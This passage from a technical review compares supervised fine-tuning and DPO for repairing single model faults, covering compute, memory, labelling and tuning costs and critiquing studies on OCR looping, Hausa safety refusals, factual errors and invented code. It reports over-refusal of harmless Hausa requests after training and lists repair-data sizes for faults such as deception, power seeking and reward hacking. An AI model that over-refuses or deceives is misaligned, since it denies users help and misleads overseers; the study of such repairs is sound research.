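The figure for self-written answers comes from *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025), which adds $2N$ for generation to the $6N$ for training. For self-distillation, the table uses the accounting in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026), with a teacher as large as the student. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* estimates that penalizing negative examples roughly doubles the computation in an SFT step. Adding a penalty on rejected answers therefore removes most of SFT's computational advantage over DPO.

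### The search for failures

With a 7-billion-parameter model, 1,000 training items and 500 tokens per answer, one pass of SFT needs about $2.1 \times 10^{16}$ operations, and one pass of DPO needs $5.6 \times 10^{16}$ if the reference model runs during training. If a GPU sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, which is plausible for current data-centre hardware, SFT takes about a minute and DPO a little over two minutes.

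Hosted training is therefore cheap. Together AI has charged \$0.54 per million tokens for full fine-tuning of models with up to 16 billion parameters, and 2.5 times as much for DPO. At those rates, the SFT run costs about \$0.27. The DPO run costs \$0.68 if Together AI bills for only one answer per pair, and \$1.35 if it bills for both.

Now suppose the developers want real failures as the rejected answers, and the model fails on 2% of samples. Finding 1,000 failures takes about 50,000 samples. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, but this still adds up to $3.5 \times 10^{17}$ operations, about six times the DPO run and 17 times the SFT run. The cost depends heavily on the failure rate:

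| Failure rate | Samples for 1,000 failures | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 10% | 10,000 | $7 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 2% | 50,000 | $3.5 \times 10^{17}$ |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | $7 \times 10^{18}$ |

The search takes more computation than one pass of DPO when the failure rate is below one in eight. It also takes longer than the operation count suggests, because a model generates its answer one token at a time but processes all the tokens in parallel during training. The count holds only if the software keeps its intermediate results for earlier tokens. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) counts 256 forward passes for sampling one answer, apparently because its formula includes a pass over the whole text for every new token.

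SFT on the model's own good answers also depends on prompts that provoke the failure, so this search should be counted for both methods. If both start from the same search, the totals are $3.7 \times 10^{17}$ operations for SFT and $4.1 \times 10^{17}$ for DPO, a difference of about 9%. The samples that don't fail can serve as SFT targets or as chosen answers for DPO.

Using prompts on which the model fails more often saves more computation than switching to a loss that takes less computation. If the model gives in 20% of the time on some kind of question, developers need about 5,000 samples to collect 1,000 failures, compared with 50,000 at a 2% failure rate. They can also stop generating each sample once the failure is certain, which may be after ten tokens for the Sydney question.

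Creating failures deliberately removes the need to search for them. A program can replace "Canberra" with "Sydney" using almost no computation, and a model told to misbehave does so on nearly every attempt. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) builds 500 pairs this way for a fictional company that wants an enthusiastic support assistant. GPT-4.1 mini writes the chosen answer when told to be outrageously friendly and the rejected one when told to be terse and show no empathy. Failures created this way are less realistic, and in the guide's sample pair the terse answer is also far shorter than the friendly one.

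### Memory

Training has to keep the weights, the optimizer's state and the activations (intermediate results used in the backward pass) in memory. Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* that memory often limits fine-tuning before computation does. They estimate that training with Adam, the usual optimizer, takes about 18 bytes per parameter before activations, or 126 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

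A reference model kept in memory during training needs space only for its weights, because it isn't trained. At 2 bytes per parameter, it adds 14 GB, or 11%. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used open-source training library, describes loading the reference model in 8-bit form, which would halve this. Using stored scores instead removes the second copy and requires only two numbers per pair. The library's *DPO Trainer* has a setting for this, which is off by default.

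With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), developers don't need a second copy of the model to serve as the reference. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, called the adapter, so the software can switch the adapter off for the reference pass and on again for training. This saves a larger share of memory than it would if all the weights were being trained. The 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 GB for its frozen weights and perhaps 1 GB for the adapter and its optimizer records, so a separate reference model would nearly double the total.

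This shortcut gives the wrong model if the developers keep training an adapter from earlier fine-tuning. Switching that adapter off also removes the earlier fine-tuning, which they want to preserve. One of the options Hugging Face lists avoids this by merging the old adapter into the weights and training a new one on top.

Neither shortcut reduces the memory needed for activations, which grows in proportion to batch size and text length. Schmidt and colleagues point out that LoRA often doesn't solve this problem. A DPO batch holds two answers per prompt, so it needs about twice the activation memory of an SFT batch with the same prompts. Developers can reduce this memory by processing fewer pairs at a time, or by discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. Recomputing adds roughly another forward pass, which raises the computation for SFT to $8N$ and for DPO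 to $20N$.

### What someone has to label

SFT needs a good answer to each prompt. Having people write the answers is the slowest kind of labelling. At ten minutes each, 1,000 answers take 167 hours.

Preference training needs judgements about which of two answers is better, each of which might take a minute. For a rare fault, most of these judgements are useless because the pair doesn't contrast a failure with a success. If the model fails on 2% of samples and a person compares two random answers to the same prompt, exactly one of them fails in about 4% of cases, so the person would have to compare about 25 pairs on average to find a useful one.

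A detector for the failure is therefore more useful to both methods than general preferences. The detector can be a list of correct capitals if the model gets capitals wrong, or a program that counts repeated phrases if it repeats itself. Detecting flattery in open-ended advice takes a person or a judge model. The AI agents in the study by Chen and colleagues relied heavily on simple checks like the first two. 94% of their methods used data that a program had built from templates, with targets from the model's own outputs or labels computed by a rule. The study banned text from stronger models, which limited the agents' alternatives.

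Detector errors hurt the two methods differently. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers. Among 50,000 samples with a failure rate of 2%, it flags 900 real failures and 2,450 good answers. If a developer used every flagged answer as the rejected answer in a DPO pair, 73% of the rejected answers would be good. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, pairs of two good answers lowered refusal rates. Here, such pairs would also train the model to avoid whatever triggered the false flags.

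Filtered SFT uses the answers that the judge did not flag, and only 0.2% of those are failures. The good answers that the judge flags by mistake are easy to replace, though removing them biases the data against similar answers. For DPO, someone should check the flagged answers a second time, which in this example means reading 3,350 of them.

### Settings to tune

With SFT, developers mainly choose a learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and a number of passes. DPO adds $\beta$ and needs a much smaller learning rate:

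| Recipe | SFT learning rate | DPO learning rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, in *WildTrace* (2026) | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 80 |
| 1.5B model, in *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 20 |

DPO needs a small learning rate, partly because it has no natural stopping point when every label agrees, so large steps quickly carry the model too far. The Adam optimizer also contributes. It divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so multiplying the whole gradient by a constant hardly changes the step. A small $\beta$ therefore shrinks the DPO gradient but not the first updates, and only the learning rate can keep those small.

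Published values of $\beta$ are hard to transfer. OpenAI's guide suggests starting around 1, but its own code sets 0.1. Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* also starts at 0.1. The Gamayun recipe uses 5, but with a variant of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by its length in tokens. For 500-token answers, this corresponds to 0.01 in the ordinary DPO loss.

DPO's extra setting, $\beta$, multiplies the computation needed to search for good settings. In the example above, trying three learning rates for SFT takes $6.3 \times 10^{16}$ operations. Trying three learning rates with each of three values of $\beta$ for DPO takes $5.0 \times 10^{17}$, or $3.9 \times 10^{17}$ if all nine runs share the stored reference scores. That is more than the search for failures takes. The developers also have to run the four tests of isolation on each of the nine models and read some of its answers.

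### How many examples

OpenAI's guide suggests thousands to tens of thousands of pairs for DPO, depending on the use. General-purpose training uses far more. The main recipe in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) has about 1.9 million SFT examples and 259,000 preference pairs. Single-fault repairs have mostly used less data. The sycophancy repairs by Lai and colleagues and by Pandey each used about a thousand pairs, although an experiment on a text-recognition model, described in the next section, used 49,170.

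Chen and colleagues provide the widest range of examples. They extracted the size of the main training set from the write-ups of 1,449 of the agents' 1,601 methods:

| Fault | Median training examples |
|---|---|
| Social bias | about 300 |
| Privacy violation | 350 |
| Deception, sycophancy, power seeking | 430 to 470 |
| Jailbreaks | 900 |
| Reward hacking | 1,000 |
| Prompt injection | 1,490 |
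| Concealing uncertainty | 2,010 |
| Hallucination | 2,800 |

Methods with more data did not generally score better. The clear exception was power seeking, where the lowest-scoring tenth of methods averaged 286 examples and the highest-scoring tenth averaged 530. The rank correlation between number of examples and score was just as strong for hallucination (0.66), but the top and bottom tenths differed by only 4% in average number of examples. The correlation was weaker for reward hacking and was based on only 34 methods. For the other seven faults, the correlation was between −0.12 and +0.11.

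A few hundred to a few thousand examples can be enough for a measurable repair. In the experiment on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, around 2,400 examples covered all ten faults. These figures don't show that more data is useless. The agents reported the sizes themselves, and better methods also differed in their losses, filters and settings. The limit of about 30 minutes of training must also have discouraged large sets. The winning recipe against deception used about five times the median number of examples for that fault.

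### A small model with very few pairs

The data can also be too few for preference training to add much. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines. After SFT, they applied DPO with Shakespeare's lines as the chosen answer and the model's own as the rejected one. To get the rejected answers they sampled ten continuations per poem, dropped those that were too close to the original or too far from it, and took the worst of the rest. The score measures overlap with the original text on a scale of 0 to 100:

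| Data for DPO | Pairs | Best score | Gain over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same poems as SFT | 97 | 41.94 | +0.19 |
| Poems held back from SFT | 65 | 41.74 | +0.28 |
| Held-back poems, five rejected answers each | 325 | 41.46 | 0 |

The gains are tiny and come from single training runs tested on 12 poems. The scores also imply that SFT on all the poems beat SFT on half of them by 0.29, so using the second half for DPO gained no more than using it for SFT.

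In the last row, five times as many pairs from the same poems gave no gain. Feng and Yang attribute this to repeating a narrow set of prompts. The evidence is weak, but it suggests that developers should look for failures on new prompts before collecting more failures on the old ones.

The same study compared the methods on a much larger task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, with 283,011 training examples. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%. Changing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 changed the result by at most 0.06 points. The algebra for a single word choice predicts this similarity. With only two possible answers, any probability SFT adds to the right one must come from the wrong one, so both losses push in the same direction.

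Neither task resembles a narrow repair. A sonnet by Shakespeare differs from one by GPT-2 in almost every respect, so those pairs don't isolate any one difference. A yes-or-no question has only one right answer, so there are no other good answers for training to preserve. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print also omits the reference model. Their results are a reasonable warning against expecting much from a few dozen loosely matched pairs, but they don't show how many well-matched pairs it would take to fix the Sydney failure.

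## Experiments that tried both methods on one failure

Besides the sycophancy and jailbreak experiments in earlier sections, four studies have each used both SFT and DPO to train models against a single failure: endless repetition, unsafe answers in Hausa, factual errors, or invented names in code. DPO reduced repetition when it followed SFT. It did better than SFT on factual errors but far worse on invented names in code. The Hausa results are hard to interpret.

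### DPO after SFT

A model that transcribes scanned documents sometimes gets stuck and repeats a line until it reaches its output limit. Even a few such loops can add substantially to processing time. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) estimate that replacing the looping requests with average ones would have cut the processing time for three document collections by 4%, 10% and 42%.

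Cardoso and colleagues started with SFT on five models that take images and text, using about 40,000 pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese, transcribed by larger models. For the DPO stage, they took 23,726 of these pages and gathered five transcriptions of each, four from models that had done well after SFT and one from the existing labels. A judge model scored every transcription from 0 to 1,000, and the higher-scoring one in each pair became the chosen answer. The researchers dropped pairs in which both answers scored below 800 or the gap was small, and they deliberately kept looping transcriptions as rejected answers. This left 49,170 pairs.

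The test set has 496 other pages. An output counts as a loop if it hits the limit and contains repeated text. The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and measures overlap with the correct transcription. Numbers of pages are in brackets:

| Model | Loops before training | Loops after SFT | Loops after SFT and DPO | Quality after SFT | Quality after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanonets 3B | 2.62% | 1.61% (8) | 0.20% (1) | 0.917 | 0.921 |
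| olmOCR 7B | 1.41% | 1.01% (5) | 0.40% (2) | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2.42% | 1.61% (8) | 1.01% (5) | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.60% | 3.23% (16) | 1.41% (7) | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.96% | 16.13% (80) | 4.03% (20) | 0.640 | 0.654 |

All five models looped less after DPO, but only Gemma's drop is too large to be chance. Nanonets' 88% reduction is a drop from 8 pages to 1. If both versions of the model were equally prone to loops, chance would still split nine loops at least that unevenly about 4% of the time. After DPO, olmOCR looped on three fewer pages, or two fewer according to another table in the same paper.

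In the smaller Qwen model, SFT caused most of the looping that DPO then reduced. The model looped on 3 pages before any training, on 16 after SFT and on 7 after DPO. Its quality score fell from 0.819 to 0.793 during DPO. Fewer loops should have raised the score, so quality on the remaining pages probably fell by more than the overall score did.

The pairs also weren't built to isolate looping. If the four models looped on 1–2% of the pages, as the better ones did in the test, they produced roughly 950 to 1,900 loops. Each loop can appear in at most four pairs, so at most 3,800 to 7,600 pairs, or 8–15% of the total, would include a loop. The rest would contrast better and worse transcriptions without loops. Looping fell in all five models, while quality hardly changed in three of them, so the rejected loops probably had some effect of their own. The experiment can't show how much.

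Cardoso and colleagues did not train a comparison group of models with continued SFT on the chosen answers, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in looping was due to DPO itself. DPO added three to five passes over transcriptions that were often better than the model's own, and more SFT on those might also have reduced looping. Lai and colleagues did include this comparison in their sycophancy repair, and continued SFT achieved about a third of DPO's improvement. It is also unclear how independent Cardoso and colleagues' test was. They write that the test pages played no part in training or model selection, but also that they chose the DPO settings partly by "benchmark performance".

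Some pages contain legitimate repetition, such as identical rows in a form or long lines of dots in a table of contents. A model that had learned to avoid all repetition would cut these short, but this over-correction would barely change an average over 496 pages.

### Refusals in Hausa

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, also ran DPO after SFT, to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. They machine-translated 10,000 preference pairs from an English safety dataset, and people corrected 3,000 of them. They trained one SFT model on the corrected examples and another on all 10,000, then trained each further with DPO.

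The test had 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests, and Gemini judged the answers. The helpfulness score counts partly helpful answers as half. The quality score does the same for refusals in passable but awkward Hausa:

| Training | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness on harmless requests | Language quality of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 9.6% | 25.6% | 0.021 |
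| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 18.0% | 0.238 |
| The same, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 25.5% | 0.023 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 0.350 |
| The same, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 23.5% | 0.036 |

The share of harmless requests wrongly refused fell from 40.5% to 11.0% with DPO. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the model how to refuse fluently and DPO teaches it when to refuse. But all the training prompts come from categories of harm, and harmless requests appear only in the test, so DPO did not directly train the model to answer them. If anything, training it to prefer refusals to harmful answers should have made it refuse more.

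A better explanation is that DPO undid the SFT. The DPO models score close to the original model on every measure in the table, including fluency, where SFT's gain nearly disappeared. The published examples follow the same pattern. When asked what *dahu* is (a food made from millet), the original model and both DPO models replied in Chinese, while both SFT models gave incorrect answers in Hausa. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the original model and the DPO models wrote garbled descriptions of the shop.

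There is no obvious reason for DPO to return a model so precisely to its starting point, but a software error could do it. Both stages used LoRA, and if the second adapter ran on the original model without the first, most of the SFT would be missing. Lemofouet and colleagues describe DPO as starting from the SFT model but don't explain how they combined the adapters, so this is only a guess. Anyone with the models could check by comparing answers with and without the first adapter.

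The perfect refusal rates are also weak evidence. The judge only decided whether an answer was safe, so incoherent text counted as a refusal. The target failure, helping with a harmful request in Hausa, never occurred in the test, even before training. Over-refusal did vary, and SFT had introduced it by training only on harmful requests. The obvious remedy would be to add harmless requests with helpful answers to the training set, but the study didn't test this for either method.

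With all 10,000 examples, DPO cut false refusals by more than half, but helpfulness fell slightly, from 26.0% to 23.5%, so the model was still failing to help even when it did not refuse.

### DPO instead of SFT on factual errors

The best case for preference pairs comes from work on factual errors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Self-Memory Alignment* that a model that answers a question wrongly often gets it right if it can try several times with more randomness. The model knows the right answer, as it does in the Sydney failure, but doesn't use that knowledge reliably.

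Zhang and colleagues built about 181,000 short factual questions in Chinese from an online encyclopedia. For each training question, the model wrote eight answers at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. A second model compared these with the standard answer, and they paired right answers with wrong ones, up to eight pairs per question. Both answers in a pair therefore came from the model being trained and were sampled in the same way.

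They also tried answers from elsewhere. The "dataset" answers in the table are short right and wrong answers by GPT-4. Accuracy is the share of 3,462 new questions answered correctly, and the average change covers six benchmarks, four of them on other kinds of factual task and one on general requests:

| Training | Qwen2 7B accuracy | Qwen2 average change | Baichuan1 accuracy | Baichuan1 average change |
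|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | – | 48.2% | – |
| SFT on the model's own right answers | 55.4% | −0.7 | 51.3% | +1.3 |
| SFT on dataset answers | 50.4% | −23.2 | 55.9% | −10.2 |
| DPO, own right over own wrong answers | 58.8% | +2.2 | 58.3% | +5.0 |
| DPO, right over wrong dataset answers | 55.8% | −0.7 | 49.1% | −1.4 |
| DPO, right dataset answers over own wrong ones | not tested | not tested | 5.4% | −21.6 |

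With the model's own answers, DPO beat SFT by 3.4 points on Qwen2 and 7.0 on Baichuan1. Sampling error on a test of this size is a little under one point per model, so the choice of test questions alone is unlikely to explain either gap.

The bottom two rows used the same kind of chosen answer, but accuracy fell from 48.2% to 5.4% when the rejected answers came from Baichuan1 itself. GPT-4's answers were short and Baichuan1's were not, so the pairs differed in style as well as in truth. SFT on the dataset answers raised Baichuan1's accuracy to 55.9% but badly damaged its other abilities. Using pairs from mismatched sources can therefore be much worse than using no pairs.

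In the dataset pairs, the wrong answer usually repeats the right one with a single detail changed. For example, one answer gives 1954 as the date of the first microwave amplifier, and the other gives 1958. Training on these planted failures changed accuracy by less than one point in either model, while using the model's own mistakes as the rejected answers worked much better.

Combining SFT and DPO didn't improve on DPO alone. DPO alone took Baichuan1 to 57.4% with 24,000 training questions and to 58.3% with the full set. SFT followed by DPO reached 54.7%, and training on the sum of their losses reached 57.2%. This supports the earlier suggestion that a first round of SFT helps little when the model can already write the right answer.

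After SFT on the model's own right answers, a judge preferred the trained Baichuan1 to the original on general requests only 37.6% of the time, compared with 64.0% after DPO. The theory in an earlier section wouldn't predict this side effect of SFT. One possible reason is that the targets were sampled at a higher temperature than in ordinary use, so SFT may have taught the model some of that extra randomness along with the facts. In DPO, both the preferred and rejected answers were sampled at the high temperature, so much of its effect should have cancelled. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but sampling the SFT targets at normal temperature would be an easy way to do so.

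The comparison isn't quite fair to SFT, partly because the basic SFT run used one answer per question, while DPO could use up to eight pairs. Training on every right answer raised SFT's accuracy on Baichuan1 only from 51.3% to 52.4%, so the number of answers probably wasn't the main problem. But the experiment didn't include a run with shuffled pairs, and the published results don't include repeated runs with different random seeds.

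The tests also reward guessing, because they count "I don't know" as wrong. A model would lose points if it became evasive, but not if it stopped admitting ignorance. A repair for factual errors should preserve a model's willingness to admit ignorance, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure this separately.

### DPO instead of SFT on invented code

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. It studies the small models behind autocomplete in code editors, which fill a gap using the code before and after it. These models sometimes call a function that doesn't exist or use an undefined variable.

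Erfanian and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with SFT, DPO and ORPO on the same 100,000 examples. The chosen answers were lines that developers had written, taken from public code in eight languages. Three GPT-5 models created the rejected answers by introducing one plausible mistake into each line, such as an invented method name. SFT used only the developers' lines, while DPO and ORPO used the pairs.

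The main test has 1,950 gaps from Delulu, a benchmark of such mistakes. Exact match is the share of completions identical to the developer's code, ignoring whitespace. Edit similarity gives partial credit and runs from 0 to 1. In the rows marked "cut", the researchers removed any lines beyond the number in the correct answer:

| | No training | SFT | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, exact match | 42.9% | 61.7% | 62.4% | 24.2% |
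| 7B, exact match, cut | 48.8% | 61.8% | 62.4% | 25.8% |
| 7B, edit similarity | 0.628 | 0.852 | 0.856 | 0.362 |
| 7B, edit similarity, cut | 0.770 | 0.850 | 0.855 | 0.624 |
| 3B, exact match | 45.9% | 58.7% | 59.7% | 13.3% |
| 3B, exact match, cut | 52.0% | 59.2% | 59.9% | 16.9% |

SFT gained 18.8 points at 7B, ORPO did about as well, and DPO lost 18.7 points. Erfanian and colleagues argue that DPO did worse because it doesn't teach the model where the gap ends, so the model writes past the end and fails the exact-match test.

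We can test this with the cut rows. The DPO model clearly does write too much, since removing surplus lines raises its edit similarity from 0.362 to 0.624. But its exact match rises by only 1.6 points, leaving it 36 points behind SFT and 23 points behind the untrained model under the same cut. Most of its completions must therefore contain something wrong within the permitted lines. That could still be surplus text at the end of the last line, which the cut doesn't remove. Checking how often the output begins with the correct answer would show whether it is.

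The training settings are another possible cause. Erfanian and colleagues list one set of settings, with a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and give no separate rate for DPO and no value of $\beta$. If DPO used the same rate, it was five to ten times as high as in the two DPO recipes in the previous section. Cardoso and colleagues tried rates up to $10^{-5}$, so this rate wouldn't necessarily fail, but it needed checking. The records of completed jobs list 31 SFT runs and four DPO and ORPO runs, one for each combination of method and model size, so it seems nobody tried a second setting for DPO.

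Likelihood displacement could also be the cause, because the two answers in each pair are nearly identical. ORPO's success fits this explanation because its SFT term keeps the chosen answer likely. However, the answers in Zhang and colleagues' dataset pairs were also nearly identical, and DPO on those pairs did little harm. Erfanian and colleagues don't report the log-probability of the developers' lines during training, which would have shown whether displacement occurred.

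The rejected answers seem to have helped little even when they did no harm. ORPO beat SFT by 0.7 points at 7B and 1.0 at 3B, within the test's sampling error. Erfanian and colleagues suggest that SFT did so well because they had selected examples whose mistakes were hard to spot. But they selected examples this way only in a separate experiment, so the main SFT model learned from ordinary code and gained nothing from the planted mistakes.

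SFT's gain also wasn't specific to invented names. When surplus lines are removed from both models' completions, SFT's advantage over the untrained 7B model shrinks from 18.8 to 13.0 points, so nearly a third of it came from stopping in the right place. SFT also raised the 7B model's score on gaps in control-flow code from 4.8% to 39.2%, which suggests that the untrained model had trouble with the format of the task. Exact match also counts a completion as wrong whether it contains an invented name or just writes the line differently.

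Almost all the training targets were short, and SFT lowered the 3B model's score on Python gaps spanning several lines from 27.1% to 11.0%. ORPO lowered it to 9.3%, and DPO only to 19.5%. The 7B model didn't have this problem with SFT.

### Comparing the results

| | Repetition | Hausa | Factual errors | Invented code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of DPO | After SFT | After SFT | Instead of SFT, and combined with it | Instead of SFT |
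| Source of rejected answers | SFT models and existing labels | Translated dataset | The model itself, in the best run | Planted by GPT-5 models |
| Better result on the fault | DPO stage | Unclear | DPO | SFT |
| Test 1: trained failure | Yes | Yes, but it never occurred | Yes | Only through exact match |
| Test 2: new forms | New document collections | No | Other kinds of factual question | Two untrained programming languages |
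| Test 3: neighbouring good behaviour | No | Harmless requests | No | No |
| Test 4: unrelated behaviour | Transcription quality only | Fluency and helpfulness | General requests | Other code completion |

In the study of factual errors, preference pairs worked best when the rejected answers were the model's own mistakes. The repetition study came fairly close to this by using outputs from models trained on the same task. The code study used mistakes invented by stronger models, and nobody checked whether Qwen would have made them. Whether the rejected answers are real failures may therefore matter more than the type of fault. Lai and colleagues' sycophancy repair also suggests this, since many of its rejected replies were real.

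But with so few studies, other explanations fit too. DPO may be a poor way to teach a task that the model hasn't yet learned. In the repetition study, DPO followed SFT, so the models already knew the task. The code study used DPO instead of SFT, on models that often couldn't fill a gap properly before training. The study of factual errors also used DPO without a new round of SFT, but on chat models that could already answer questions. The starting failure rate may matter too, as the sycophancy results of Irpan and colleagues suggest.

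All four studies are weakest on the third test. Only the Hausa study measured good behaviour in cases similar to the fault, and its DPO models may not have retained their supervised fine-tuning. The other three studies can show that a fault became rarer, but not that the model learned the right rule for avoiding it.

### A fair test

None of the four studies separates the effect of the rejected answer from the effects of more training, different text and different settings. An experiment on the Sydney failure could do so with five versions of the same starting model:

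| Version | Prompts | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen only | 1,000 with a wrong user | SFT on the good answers |
| Pairs | The same 1,000 | DPO on good over failing answers |
| Shuffled pairs | The same 1,000 | DPO with the labels assigned at random |
| Matched prompts | 500 with a wrong user and 500 with a right one | SFT on the correct response to each |
| Matched pairs | The same 500 and 500 | DPO on correct over incorrect responses |

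The researchers would sample the answers from the model itself at its normal temperature and use the same good answers for SFT and DPO. The first two versions would then differ only in the rejected answer and the loss that uses it. Training on shuffled pairs, as in Pandey's sham run, would show how much of DPO's effect comes from extra updates on this text. The matched versions would show whether contrasting prompts can replace contrasting answers, and whether pairs still help once the prompts are balanced.

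Rejected answers would be awkward to collect for prompts where the user is right, because the model may almost never contradict the user on them. The researchers would have to plant many of these answers, and they should then plant the same share of the failures on the other prompts. Otherwise the planted style would appear only in answers to prompts where the user is right.

Giving each method the same amount of computation is complicated because SFT would need extra passes over its data, which may make the model memorize its targets rather than improve. It would be more informative to save each model at many points during training and compare versions with the same failure rate. If SFT and DPO both reduce how often the model agrees with wrong users to 5%, the better method is the one that changes the model's other behavior less. Researchers can also report the total computation each method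 used to reach that rate.

Both methods also need equal tuning. The researchers could try nine settings for each version, choose the best on a separate set of questions, and train it with five random seeds. Otherwise, a result like the one for code could reflect a single badly chosen learning rate.

The tests need many more prompts than most of these studies had. To distinguish a failure rate of 2% from one of 1% reliably takes roughly 2,300 prompts for each model. For over-correction, about 430 prompts would be enough to tell a rate of 10% from one of 5%. These should cover three situations:

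- The user is right, and so was the model before the user spoke.
- The user is right, and the model would otherwise have given a wrong answer.
- The user corrects a real mistake that the model has just made.

The first situation tests whether the model contradicts everyone, and the other two test whether it has started ignoring what users say. The researchers would also have to run the second and fourth isolation tests, which cover new forms of the failure and unrelated behaviour.

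Training all 70 runs would take about six hours on one GPU, assuming the 7-billion-parameter model and 500-token answers from the previous section and three passes over the data per run. Generating and judging the test answers would take longer, and finding the failures could take longer still if they are rare.

Repeating the experiment on a second fault would show whether the results carry over. Endless repetition would be a good choice because it has no natural matched prompts, so the experiment would need only the first three versions. The experiment would also compare DPO on rejected loops with more SFT on the same good transcriptions, which the DharmaOCR study did not do.
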